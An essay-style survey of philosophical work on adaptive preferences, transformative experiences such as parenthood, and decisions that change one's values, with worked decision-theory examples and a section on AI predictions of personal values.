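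The exclusion is less insulting than calling these people irrational, but it silences those who know most about living without the capability. It is also unclear whom the exclusion covers. Begon sometimes calls a preference unreliable if the person formed it without the capability, and sometimes if the person never experienced what they reject. Someone paralyzed at thirty formed her present preferences without mobility but remembers having it, so her preferences are unreliable by the first test but not by the second.

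Rosa Terlazzo narrows the concept of adaptive preferences by its purpose. According to Begon, she requires any account of them to be useful in fighting marginalization and oppression. It must cover the standard cases, explain why they deserve suspicion, and leave out preferences that have nothing to do with politics. This excludes the opera singer and the fox. But the requirement is a test for theories, and an aid worker couldn't use it to decide which of two villagers to worry about. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo also argues that a preference that deserves political suspicion may by now be good for the person who has it. A government might therefore have reason to stop producing such preferences in young people, but no reason to deprive older people of what they already prefer.

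### Investigating, widening options and overriding

People who call a preference adaptive may want to do any of three things about it, and evidence that justifies one may not justify the others.

Investigating whether a preference is adaptive needs little justification. It is enough that what people say they want closely follows what they can get, and that what they can get falls short in something as serious as food or health. The Singur survey was a good reason to examine the widows. But even questions are a burden. Disabled people who say they are happy have to keep proving it to strangers, and after decades of research, a bare suspicion that they have adapted is no longer a good reason to make them do it again.

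To decide whether to widen people's options, we need to know what they lack, whether they are entitled to it, and whether providing it would take away something they value more. We don't need to know whether their preferences have adapted. A city can put ramps on its public buildings without first establishing that wheelchair users are unhappy. A village can have a well whether its women are resigned to dirty water, as Nussbaum thought, or merely pessimistic about getting anything better, as Baber thinks. What people do with a new option is useful evidence about what they wanted, as it was with Vasanti, but it isn't conclusive, because habits can outlast the conditions that formed them.

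To override someone's stated wishes for her own good, we would need evidence about her in particular, showing that what she wants will do her serious harm, that she would probably reject it if she had better information and real alternatives, and that forcing her would not make things worse. Theories of adaptive preference provide almost none of this evidence, because they describe how people in certain conditions tend to form preferences, and a tendency in a group is weak evidence about one member.

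Baber's own example of a genuine change of preference shows how little diagnosing such a change contributes, even in an extreme case. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, a hostage named Kristin Ehnmark telephoned the Swedish prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. Baber takes this as proof that her values had changed. But Ehnmark also said she was afraid the police would attack and get the hostages killed, so leaving may have looked to her like the least bad option, much as staying did to Vasanti. The authorities refused, and they had good reasons to whether or not her preferences had adapted, since the robbers were armed and had no right to take anyone anywhere. Afterwards she met one of the men several times and their families became friends. By then she was free and in no danger, and nobody had grounds to stop her.

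## Choosing an experience one cannot imagine beforehand

The question of whether an adaptive preference deserves weight arises after the person already has it, but a woman deciding whether to have a child has to act before her preferences change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that such a person often can't choose rationally in the way most people think she should, by imagining each future and picking the one she expects to be better for her.

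In Paul's best-known example, Dracula gives you one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires are delighted, and one who knows you well is sure that you would be happy too, but he says you would have to become a vampire to understand why. In her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul adds that vampires are not known for their honesty and that the bite may have twisted their desires.

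An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could have learned this only by having the experience. It is personally transformative if it changes her central preferences or her sense of who she is. Tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks that having a first child usually is too. A change in values would cause difficulties even for someone who could foresee it perfectly, so it helps to begin with what the chooser can't know.

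### From Mary's room to the nursery

Paul starts with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about color vision, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she first sees something red. Jackson used the story to argue that not all facts are physical. David Lewis rejected that conclusion but agreed that Mary needed the experience. He had never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, and held that no lessons could teach him what it tastes like. Telling him that it resembles Marmite would help only if he had tasted Marmite.

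Paul asks what Mary should do if someone offers to let her out. Seeing red might delight or terrify her, and she has no idea how intense either feeling would be. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), Paul argues that people without children are in the same position:

1. To choose rationally, a person must assign at least a rough value to each outcome and take the option with the highest expected value.
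2. When she decides whether to have a first child, much of what matters to her is what being a parent would be like.
3. She can rationally assign a value to this only if she knows what it would be like.
4. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
5. So she can't work out the expected value of having a child.
6. So she can't rationally decide on this basis to have a child, or to remain childless.

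Special rules for decisions under ignorance don't avoid the problem. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner who has eaten good and bad seafood can follow it by ordering the steak, but someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad it could taste. She could list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but Paul replies that she still could only guess how delicious or how disgusting.

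Paul accepts that people can have children for other reasons, such as wanting an heir or more help on the farm, and that they can evaluate these reasons in advance. But she thinks the experience of being a parent could be good or bad enough to outweigh them. In a survey of the debate also called *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) points out that Paul's argument depends on treating utilities as real mental states that people consult when they deliberate. Economists who treat utility as a summary of a person's preferences can call the choice to have a child rational as long as those preferences are consistent.

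Paul accepts that, on her view, it isn't rational for someone who can't have children to be deeply sad because she expected to love being a parent, though she adds that such sadness is neither wrong nor blameworthy. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that the problem would extend to almost every decision. If Mary leaves her black-and-white room and someone asks her on a date, there is some chance that accepting will eventually make her a parent, so she couldn't rationally decide whether to go. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices.

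### Similar experiences, imagination and testimony

Some critics reject the fourth premise. Elizabeth Harman argued that a person can learn much about parenthood by bringing up a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Paul thinks these experiences are too different from having a child. Babysitting teaches someone to change diapers, but it doesn't involve pregnancy, birth or the hormonal changes of new parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replied to Harman that someone with close enough experience may already know what parenthood is like, so having a child would not be epistemically transformative for her.

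That answer is consistent, but it means the argument doesn't apply to people who have already had the experience, and there may be many of them. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a statistician's blog post, notes that people often decide whether to have a second or third child already knowing what having the first was like.

Amy Kind thinks that imagining parenthood is harder than imagining an evening of babysitting, but not a fundamentally different task. A person with a good imagination can start from the babysitting and scale it up. But she may scale up the wrong parts. If she starts from a tiring evening, she will get the exhaustion roughly right but may leave out the love. Kind's method also works poorly for someone born deaf who is considering a cochlear implant, because she has no experience of hearing to scale up.

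Dougherty and colleagues accept that we can't know in advance what some experiences are like, but reject the third premise. In their main example, Mary reads about a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands have tried it, all of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to think she would value it too. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to avoid it.

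Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that she agrees with them about the Mystery Closet, but she thinks a special difficulty arises when people who have had an experience disagree widely about its value, as parents do. Dougherty and colleagues reply that this is ordinary uncertainty. If half of those who try durian like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think she has an even chance of liking it, and whether she tries it can depend on her attitude to risk. They also separate two kinds of ignorance that Paul's examples combine. Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like, and she doesn't know whether it will be frightening or delightful. Only the second kind stops her from giving the experience a definite value, and decision theory is designed to handle that kind of uncertainty.

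This seems to refute the third premise as Paul stated it in 2015. It doesn't show that anyone has good enough evidence about parenthood, where testimony is plentiful but contradictory.

### Putting probabilities on one's own utilities

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew builds this uncertainty into the calculation. Decision theorists normally assign probabilities to states of the world, such as whether it will rain. Pettigrew has the chooser also assign probabilities to the utilities an outcome might have for her. She then calculates expected utility in the usual way, weighting each possible utility by its probability.

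In his example, someone who has never tasted Vegemite can bet on a fair coin. Heads wins a slice of toast with Vegemite and tails loses £1. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she would like it. With invented utilities, and 0 for refusing the bet, her calculation looks like this:

| Coin | Her reaction to Vegemite | Probability | Utility of betting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
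| Heads | Would like it | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Heads | Would dislike it | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Tails | Would like it | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Tails | Would dislike it | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |

The total is −0.5, so she should refuse. If she thought her chance of liking it was 60 percent, the total would be 0.5 and she should accept. In both cases she can decide without imagining the taste.

Pettigrew treats parenthood the same way. Suppose a woman gives her childless life a utility of 50 and thinks being a parent would be worth either 80 or 20 to her. She reads a survey of people like her in which 70 percent gave parenthood a high utility and 30 percent a low one. If she has no other evidence, the expected utility of having a child is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, which is more than 50, so she should have one. She should remain childless if the probability that parenthood would be worth 80 to her is below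 one half.

Paul objects that relying on statistics about other people is an inauthentic way to choose. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because statistics suggest that childless people do better. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should count for nothing. Pettigrew answers that someone who uses a survey in this way is using other people's answers to find out about herself, not deferring to the majority. She would stop relying on the survey if she learned that the respondents' tastes were drastically different from hers in everything else.

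Sally also doesn't need to ignore her feelings. If she has longed for a child since she was twelve, she should look at how parenthood turned out for others who had longed for it. But Sarah Moss argued in 2018 that people facing transformative choices often can't tell which group they belong to. Suppose half of all women describe giving birth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her chance of finding birth miraculous is one half. Nobody is sure which traits affect how parenthood turns out.

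Moss argues that such a person doesn't know the probabilities. Pettigrew can reply that she doesn't need to know them. If she can't tell which group she is in, she can average over the groups and act on her best estimate. But that estimate might be very poor, and the reply won't satisfy someone who thinks we should make irreversible choices only on the basis of what we know.

In 2020, Yoaav Isaacs identified a more technical difficulty, which arises because decision theorists derive utilities from a person's own attitudes to gambles. If a woman gives her best possible life 100 and her worst 0, then parenthood is worth 80 to her when she is indifferent between certainly being a parent and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best life and a 20 percent chance of the worst. That 80 measures parenthood against her own other options, but it can't be used to compare parenthood with anything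 in someone else's life, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and units.

To convert a mother's utilities into her own, the childless woman would have to match two points on the mother's scale to points on her own. If the mother's 0 and 100 correspond to the woman's 20 and 70, the mother's 80 becomes 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, which is better than the 50 she gives her childless life. If the mother's 0 still corresponds to 20 but her 100 corresponds to only 50, the same 80 becomes 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44, which is worse. We have no agreed way of finding these matches.

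Surveys usually ask people how much they like something rather than trying to measure utilities. But two people who both say "extremely" may not mean the same thing, and how much a person likes an outcome is only part of its value to her. It may be better to ask parents for comparisons, such as whether they would give up parenthood to get their old careers back. A childless woman who knows how much she values a similar career could then place parenthood above or below it without converting any numbers. This method's weakness is that the answers come from people parenthood has already changed.

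Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, doubts that gambles can measure the value of every transformative experience. Mountaineers value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and a teacher may be proud of having stayed hopeful in a school where she could easily have become jaded. If risk is part of an experience's value, comparing a certain outcome with a gamble can assign the experience the wrong utility. This objection challenges how Pettigrew measures utilities in some cases more than it challenges the idea of averaging over them.

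### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that a woman should ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, whether or not the experience turns out to be good, rather than whether she would enjoy it. She can know now whether she wants this discovery. Paul calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value, and thinks that a person can rationally become a parent, or a vampire, for its sake.

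Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, thinks curiosity about the taste is the right basis for deciding whether to try durian, at least when nothing else is at stake. But saying that one went to war to find out how fighting feels would sound frivolous and self-absorbed. Having a child creates a new person, and a parent who did it mainly out of curiosity would have left a good deal out of the decision.

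Villiger reports two further objections. If the unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh the benefit of having an heir, it could presumably outweigh the benefit of a discovery too. And curiosity doesn't help someone choose between two lives that are both new to her, such as becoming a parent and becoming a nun.

Paul could say that discovering what an experience is like is valuable however the experience turns out, so the chooser needn't weigh the discovery against how good or bad the experience would be. But then a curious person would have the same reason to spend a year in solitary confinement. To explain why she should refuse, Paul has to let her consider how bad it would probably be, which means estimating the value of an experience she has never had. If she is allowed to do that for solitary confinement, it is hard to see why she shouldn't be allowed to do it for parenthood.

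### Experiments on transformative choices

Paul's second premise is partly a claim about what people care about, which psychologists can test. Experiments by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) cast doubt on whether what an experience would be like is as central to people's decisions as she assumes. In *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*, Zoh, Paul and Crockett (2024) offer another explanation of such findings, which is that people tend to give more weight to things they find easy to evaluate. In a study by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one of two second-hand dictionaries offered more for a small one in perfect condition than for a much larger one with a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, because the comparison showed them that it had a lot of entries.

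If the same bias affects decisions about children, a couple may talk mostly about money because they can work out the cost of childcare but not what parenthood will feel like. Zoh and colleagues' experiments supported this explanation, and also the hypothesis that people care about the experience itself. Chituc, Paul and Crockett, in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, likewise found that participants considered the experience important. These results support Paul's description of what people want from a decision, but they can't show that people are unable to get it.

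A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. People may be bad at both. But Paul's argument depends on new experiences being different from familiar ones, and if people predict their feelings about a first child as well as their feelings about familiar events, it is not obvious what the difference is. She could answer that people can predict how happy they will be without knowing what that happiness will be like.

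### Predictions from AI systems

An AI system could collect far more testimony than any prospective parent could, and match it to her more closely. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026), Villiger argues that this would not make transformative choices rational. He assumes that the system is unbiased and draws the right conclusions from the available data, so his argument doesn't depend on the faults of current systems.

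A film service can infer what viewers like from what they watch, but Villiger thinks this method fails for parenthood. If people don't know whether having a child is the better option when they choose it, their choice isn't evidence that it was. A system could instead use a woman's messages, posts and viewing habits to try to predict how much she would value being a parent. (Bioethicists have proposed a similar tool for patients who can't speak for themselves.) Villiger objects that the system can't predict anything from these data without also relying on a generalization, and he considers two kinds.

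Suppose the woman watches a lot of baby videos. This is evidence about her future only if other people who watched such videos went on to enjoy being parents, so the prediction rests on their values for parenthood. Alternatively, the system may use the fact that whenever she has written warmly about an option, she has later valued it highly, and that she writes warmly about having children. This prediction rests on her own values, but for things like jobs and holidays. Villiger says that either way, her value for being a parent remains hidden, and she has no way to choose between the two predictions if they conflict.

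Villiger is right about where the evidence comes from, but that doesn't make it inadequate. A doctor who predicts that a drug will suit a patient also relies on how other patients responded to it and how this patient responded to other drugs. If these two kinds of evidence disagree, the doctor can give more weight to whichever has predicted better in the past. Pettigrew's reply to Paul also applies here, because a prediction based on other people can still be a prediction about the person choosing. Villiger's stronger objection, which he takes from Isaacs, is that the system may have no way to express other people's values on her scale.

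Villiger also considers digital twins, language models that developers adjust with one person's data so that they answer as that person would. In principle, developers could change a woman's twin to represent how parenthood would alter her values, and she could then talk to it. The aim is to make her future self less of a stranger to her. Villiger doubts that anyone could build an accurate twin at present, partly because what parenthood does to someone depends on the particular child. He also sees no reason to think it would work better than talking to a real parent who used to be like her, since the twin would only imitate someone who has brought up a child.

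Suppose, however, that the predictions were accurate. Paul conceded in 2015 that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you what values to assign, you could do the calculation. She set the case aside as science fiction, but it suggests that an accurate prediction would be enough for a rational choice even if the chooser still couldn't imagine the experience. On Paul's view such a choice would still be inauthentic, but that seems a minor drawback in the case of durian. Someone would be foolish to ignore a system that had correctly predicted her reactions to hundreds of new foods just because it couldn't convey the taste.

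Parenthood and vampirism are harder because the chooser's values change along with her knowledge. As Villiger points out, knowing exactly how her values will change doesn't settle how much weight to give her present values and how much to give her future ones. It also matters what the system predicts accurately, because developers would presumably test it by asking people afterwards how glad they were that they had gone ahead. A system that advised people on becoming vampires could pass that test every time, but the test would measure only what people say once they are vampires.

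## Choosing when the choice will change one's values

Suppose the woman who is thinking of joining a religious order knows for certain that she would come to prefer life inside if she joined, and would still prefer her present life if she stayed out. She still has to decide which values to choose by, even though she needs no more information about either life. Emigrants can face the same difficulty. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that people's values shift toward those of the society they move to.

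### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the problem almost thirty years before Paul's book. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. The big decisions that she called opting have four features:

- The choice is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and values, and to do so fairly abruptly.
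- She can't go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows all this when she chooses, and believes she has a real choice.
- The life she turns down stays in her mind as a standard for judging the one she has.

One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Someone who converts also knows his life is about to change, but he feels he has no alternative, and he comes to see his old life as wrong. (Changing one's religion isn't always converting in this sense. Gustav Mahler became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career.) A person drifts if she makes a series of small decisions without noticing what they add up to. She might take a summer job, then a promotion, then a mortgage near the office, and find at forty that she has a career she never decided on.

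Opting is a problem for decision theory because it changes the beliefs and desires that determine what is rational for a person, so a choice may be rational by her old standards but not by her new ones. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had wanted to avoid acquiring a parent's preferences, but approved of them once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that we can say whether he chose rightly without specifying on whose behalf we are asking.

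She suggests making such decisions smaller where possible. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic offered a post abroad can teach there for a term first. This is sensible, but a trial period can begin to change the values of the person trying it. A year in the convent would already have altered the values the woman used to decide whether to stay. The main difference between her and someone who drifts would be that she knew what was at stake.

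### A fiddler and a reluctant bride

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. In the table, positive numbers mean she favors a life, negative numbers mean she dislikes it, and zero means she is neutral. The last two rows use Bykvist's numbers, and the first adds an assumption about what she wants now.

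| Her values | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 3 |
| If she goes to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she goes to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

If she goes by her present values, she should choose Oxford. She can't simply go by her later values, because her two possible later selves disagree. Bykvist's solution is to count each later self's attitude only toward the life that self would be living. The Oxford philosopher would be neutral about her life (0) and the fiddler would love hers (8), so Sweden is better for her. Under a stability rule, she should choose an option only if she would still prefer it after choosing it. Both options pass, so the rule doesn't help her decide.

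In Bykvist's other example, a single woman knows that marrying would raise her standards for marriage so much that she would wish she had stayed single. If she stays single, she will wish she had married.

| Her values | Being married | Being single |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 6 |
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

She should marry according to her present values, but stay single according to Bykvist's rule, since 6 is better than −2. Neither option passes the stability rule, although staying single seems clearly better. She would be fairly happy single, even if she sometimes envied her married friends, and she would dislike being married.

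Bykvist's main argument, which he also makes in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), is that how a person would feel about a life if she were not leading it is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. An unhappy wife is not comforted by the fact that she would have admired a marriage like hers if she had stayed single. Suppose the philosopher would rate Oxford at 0 and Sweden at −2 if she lived in Oxford, and Oxford at 8 and Sweden at 6 if she lived in Sweden. She would prefer Oxford wherever she lived, yet Bykvist holds that Sweden is better for her, because she would rate her life there at 6 and her life in Oxford at 0. Although this conclusion sounds wrong at first, it is hard to see what she would gain by moving to Oxford if she would be indifferent to her life there.

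One could object that the rule ignores regret and should subtract something whenever a person would rather have had another life. Bykvist replies that a person's opinion of her whole life already reflects how her regrets feel. Subtracting for regret again can also give absurd results. Suppose a woman would be neutral about life A and would rate life B at 20, whichever of the two she led. Only if she led B, she would also dream of a life C, which she would rate at 100. Subtracting the gap between each life and the best one she would imagine while leading it gives 0 − 20 = −20 for A and 20 − 80 = −60 for B. She should then choose A, even though she would rate B higher in either life, because leading B would make her dream of C.

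Bykvist needs to compare the feelings of different possible selves. This is easy when one would like her life and the other would be neutral or worse. If one would like her life to degree 7 and the other to degree 8, he would face the difficulty that Isaacs raised about comparing different people's utilities. He thinks we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

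A more serious limitation is that the rule depends on which later preferences we count. A new vampire may love being a vampire, and a bride may come to love deferring to her husband. Bykvist assumes that all the preferences in his tables are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so we can't use his rule to determine whether the vampire's and the bride's preferences are.

The rule is also about what is good for a person, and people care about other things when they choose. Bykvist himself points out that he wants to be honest in the future even if he will by then have become dishonest and stopped caring. He could accept that he would be better off as a contented liar and still refuse to become one. Present values therefore have a stronger claim to guide a choice when they express an ideal. A nine-year-old who would trade his college fund for a lifetime's supply of football stickers has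 no ideal at stake, and he ought to consider what he will want at thirty. (Pettigrew would give some weight to each set of values.)

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often choose by asking what they will be glad to have done. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes staying in to work on a paper instead of seeing a movie because she knew she would be glad the next day. This seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she did. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older.

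The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had later. Harman agrees this shows that something is wrong with the girl's argument, but denies that it explains what. When we expect to be glad either way, we usually conclude that either choice is reasonable, and Harman thinks it isn't reasonable for the girl to have a baby now. The girl's later gladness wouldn't be a mistake either, because a young mother can admit that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer that her child exists.

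Harman's own explanation runs as follows:

1. The girl's reasoning assumes that if she can expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't then be less informed or a worse judge, she should have that preference now.
2. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth. We can treat a later self who is at least as well placed to know it as an expert.
3. Reasonable preferences can change even if nobody learns anything, because they depend partly on whom we love.
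4. The girl doesn't yet love the child, so she doesn't yet have what will make her later preference reasonable.

Expected approval is therefore good evidence only if it has the right explanation. Harman would be glad she had worked because finishing the paper was worth more than the movie, which is also why she should have worked. She argues that the evidence can be defeated if the later approval is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A recruit to the army reserves, for example, may come to admire a toughness he didn't want before he joined. The same may be true of the contented nun and the boring father. They may still have chosen well, but they needed a reason other than their later approval.

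Comparing how glad one would be about each choice doesn't solve the problem either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, but the mother would be gladder to have had the child than to have stopped at four, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence. Bykvist's rule also has trouble with this case, since it could imply that she was better off with five children if her love for the fifth raised her opinion of her whole life.

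Harman's most controversial example is about parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a form of hearing. If they decide against it, they will come to love a person whom deafness has helped shape, and they will reasonably be glad of their decision. Harman thinks this gives them no reason to decide against it now. She also thinks that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects the second claim, which Harman's explanation doesn't require. She thinks the parents' mistake is to consider how people will feel after one choice without asking how they would feel after the others.

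Howard retells a story about an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown would presumably have been glad of sound legs too, so his gratitude does not justify the injury. Howard's comparison is a useful safeguard, but it won't show the fourteen-year-old that she should wait if she would be glad either way, so she also has to ask why she would be glad.

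### Aspiration and commitment

Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both imagine a person facing a single decision, whereas the philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire new values gradually, by working at it. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student suspects that the music has a value she can't yet fully appreciate. Callard calls her reason for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better reason she expects to have later. Until then, she may also need reasons she already understands, such as wanting a good grade or the chocolate she has promised herself if she stays awake through a symphony.

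Besides predicting that she will be glad, the student treats the person she hopes to become as a better judge of music than she is. She tries to meet that person's standards, for instance by going back to a slow movement when her attention has wandered. A pill that made her love string quartets overnight would produce the same approval without this work. According to thiagovscoelho's (2023) outline of the argument, Callard thinks aspiration is a distinctive kind of rational agency that decision theory can't describe. Decision theory starts from the values a person already has, but the student is trying to acquire a new one.

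A recruit to a cult may reason much as the student does. He dimly senses something important, trusts that the teachings will make sense later, and blames himself for his doubts. Callard could say that he isn't really aspiring because the cult has nothing valuable to offer, but he can't tell that yet. He can at least ask whether he would be free to conclude that the cult has nothing to offer, as the student is free to finish the course and decide that string quartets bore her.

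The philosopher Ruth Chang explains differently how a person can choose what to value. She thinks two careers can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either, because a small raise in one wouldn't make it the better choice. Jezebel's *The Right Way to Make a Hard Choice* reports her view that in big choices we often determine value internally rather than find it in facts about the world. She thinks that when a person's other reasons have run out, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason for it. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden might in this way make herself someone who has most reason to play the fiddle. But this works only if a person's other reasons leave the choice open, so a fourteen-year-old can't make it wise to have a baby now by committing herself to it.

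For Callard, the value exists before a person can appreciate it, so the person can be wrong about it. On Chang's view, a person can create a reason that didn't exist before by committing to something. Music appreciation fits Callard's view better, because deciding that Bach is profound can't make him so, although someone might give herself a reason to choose the cello over the piano by committing to it.

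Religious conversion is more varied. The apostle Paul, struck down on the road to Damascus, neither aspired to his new faith nor chose it. Augustine spent years wanting to want a chaste life before he managed to live one, which is close to aspiration. Few believers would accept that their own commitment gave them their reason to worship God, though a nun's commitment might give her her reason to enter one order instead of another. An unbeliever who goes to Mass because he has accepted Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet, has a different kind of reason, which is to gain the eternal happiness he already values. He may begin to aspire only once he sees some value in the Mass itself.

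Becoming a parent can involve both aspiration and commitment. A couple who have spent years preparing for a child may already partly care about being parents, although they don't fully understand what it involves. This gives them a reason to grieve if they can't conceive, which Paul's account has trouble explaining. A woman who becomes pregnant by accident may not have aspired to be a parent. If her reasons for and against having the child are on a par, she can commit herself to having it, and Chang can say that this commitment gives her a new reason. But once the child is born, its needs give her reasons to look after it whether or not she committed herself.

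### The later self as a stranger

Paul worries that a person may know all about her later self and still be unable to see the world as that self will see it. Choosing for that self would then be like choosing for a stranger. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience, the philosopher Rebecca Chan raises a similar objection to Pascal's wager. If faith would turn the unbeliever into someone he can't regard as himself, the promise of infinite happiness gives him no self-interested reason to seek faith.

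One reply is that ordinary growth also changes people's values in ways they can't foresee. A ten-year-old can't see the world as she will at thirty, when she will have lost interest in most of what she now loves, but nobody thinks a stranger will have replaced her. Marcus Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), reports Rachael Briggs's argument that changing preferences were already a problem for decision theory, with or without transformative experiences. Ullmann-Margalit accepts that every choice changes us a little, but treats opting as different because the change is abrupt. Yet abruptness can't be what makes a change alienating. A person who recovers from depression within a month may feel more like herself, while addiction can slowly turn someone into a person she would once have despised.

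The encyclopedia's entry also describes experiments in which people thought that changes to their morality and personality affected who they were more than other changes did, and considered a change more drastic if they didn't want it. So a person who feels that her later self would be a stranger may partly be judging that self by her present values. If so, the feeling isn't an independent reason to trust those values over the later ones, though her judgment may still be right. The young Russian presumably knows that he will be the one who inherits the money, but he fears becoming a worse man. It would help to know what his older self could say in his defense. The music student will be able to tell her younger self, at least roughly, what she was failing to hear, whereas the landowner may only be able to say that he has grown used to being rich.

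## Combining the preferences of past, present and future selves

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contains the original version of the story about the young Russian who fears that wealth will change him. He intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. To keep his older self from reversing this decision, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he himself begs her to agree. In middle age, when his ideals have faded, he tells her that he releases her from the promise.

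Someone who has received a promise can normally cancel it, unless something clouds his judgment, as when a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes pleads for one. The landowner is lucid, but Parfit suggests that his wife may still think he can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man and the landowner is only that man's later self. This suggestion relies on what Parfit calls connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between different times in a life. Where these links are weak, he thinks we can divide a life into successive selves, much as historians divide the history of England into periods.

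The same idea also weakens the young man's position. If he and the landowner are so loosely connected, it is less clear why he may give away what would have been the landowner's property. Parfit finds it plausible that a person's promises bind only his present self. So dividing a life into selves does not settle whose preferences should prevail.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that none of them should simply get his way. He treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Her present self decides on behalf of the group and gives each member's values some weight. The value of an option a is

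V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how her values would develop, and Pₐ(s) is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses a. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that her selves at different times in s assign to that outcome. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and may differ from one s to another. She should choose the option with the highest value. The only probabilities in the calculation are her present ones, because Pettigrew thinks a rational person's current beliefs already take proper account of her beliefs at other times. Her current utilities don't take proper account of her utilities at other times, so a later self could fairly complain if she used only her current ones.

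Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job would leave her some room to make her own decisions, which she likes, while police work would leave her very little. But research on how people grow into their jobs suggests that police training would make her value conformity more. With one past, one present and one future self, and numbers that Pettigrew uses, her utilities are:

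| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she joins the police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| If she works in conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If each self has a weight of one third, joining the police is worth (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, and conservation is worth 6, so she should join the police. If she instead gives her present self a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, joining the police is worth 0.4 + 1.2 + 3.6 = 5.2, so she should choose conservation. The two jobs tie when her future self has a weight of one quarter.

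Aneri may also be unsure whether the training would change her. If there is an even chance that it would, and her future utility for police work would otherwise stay at 2, equal weights give police work about 4.7. She would need to be more than 75 percent confident of changing before equal weights favored police work. Bykvist's rule counts only how she would feel about the life she was then leading, so the comparison would be 18 with 6, and her present reluctance would not count.

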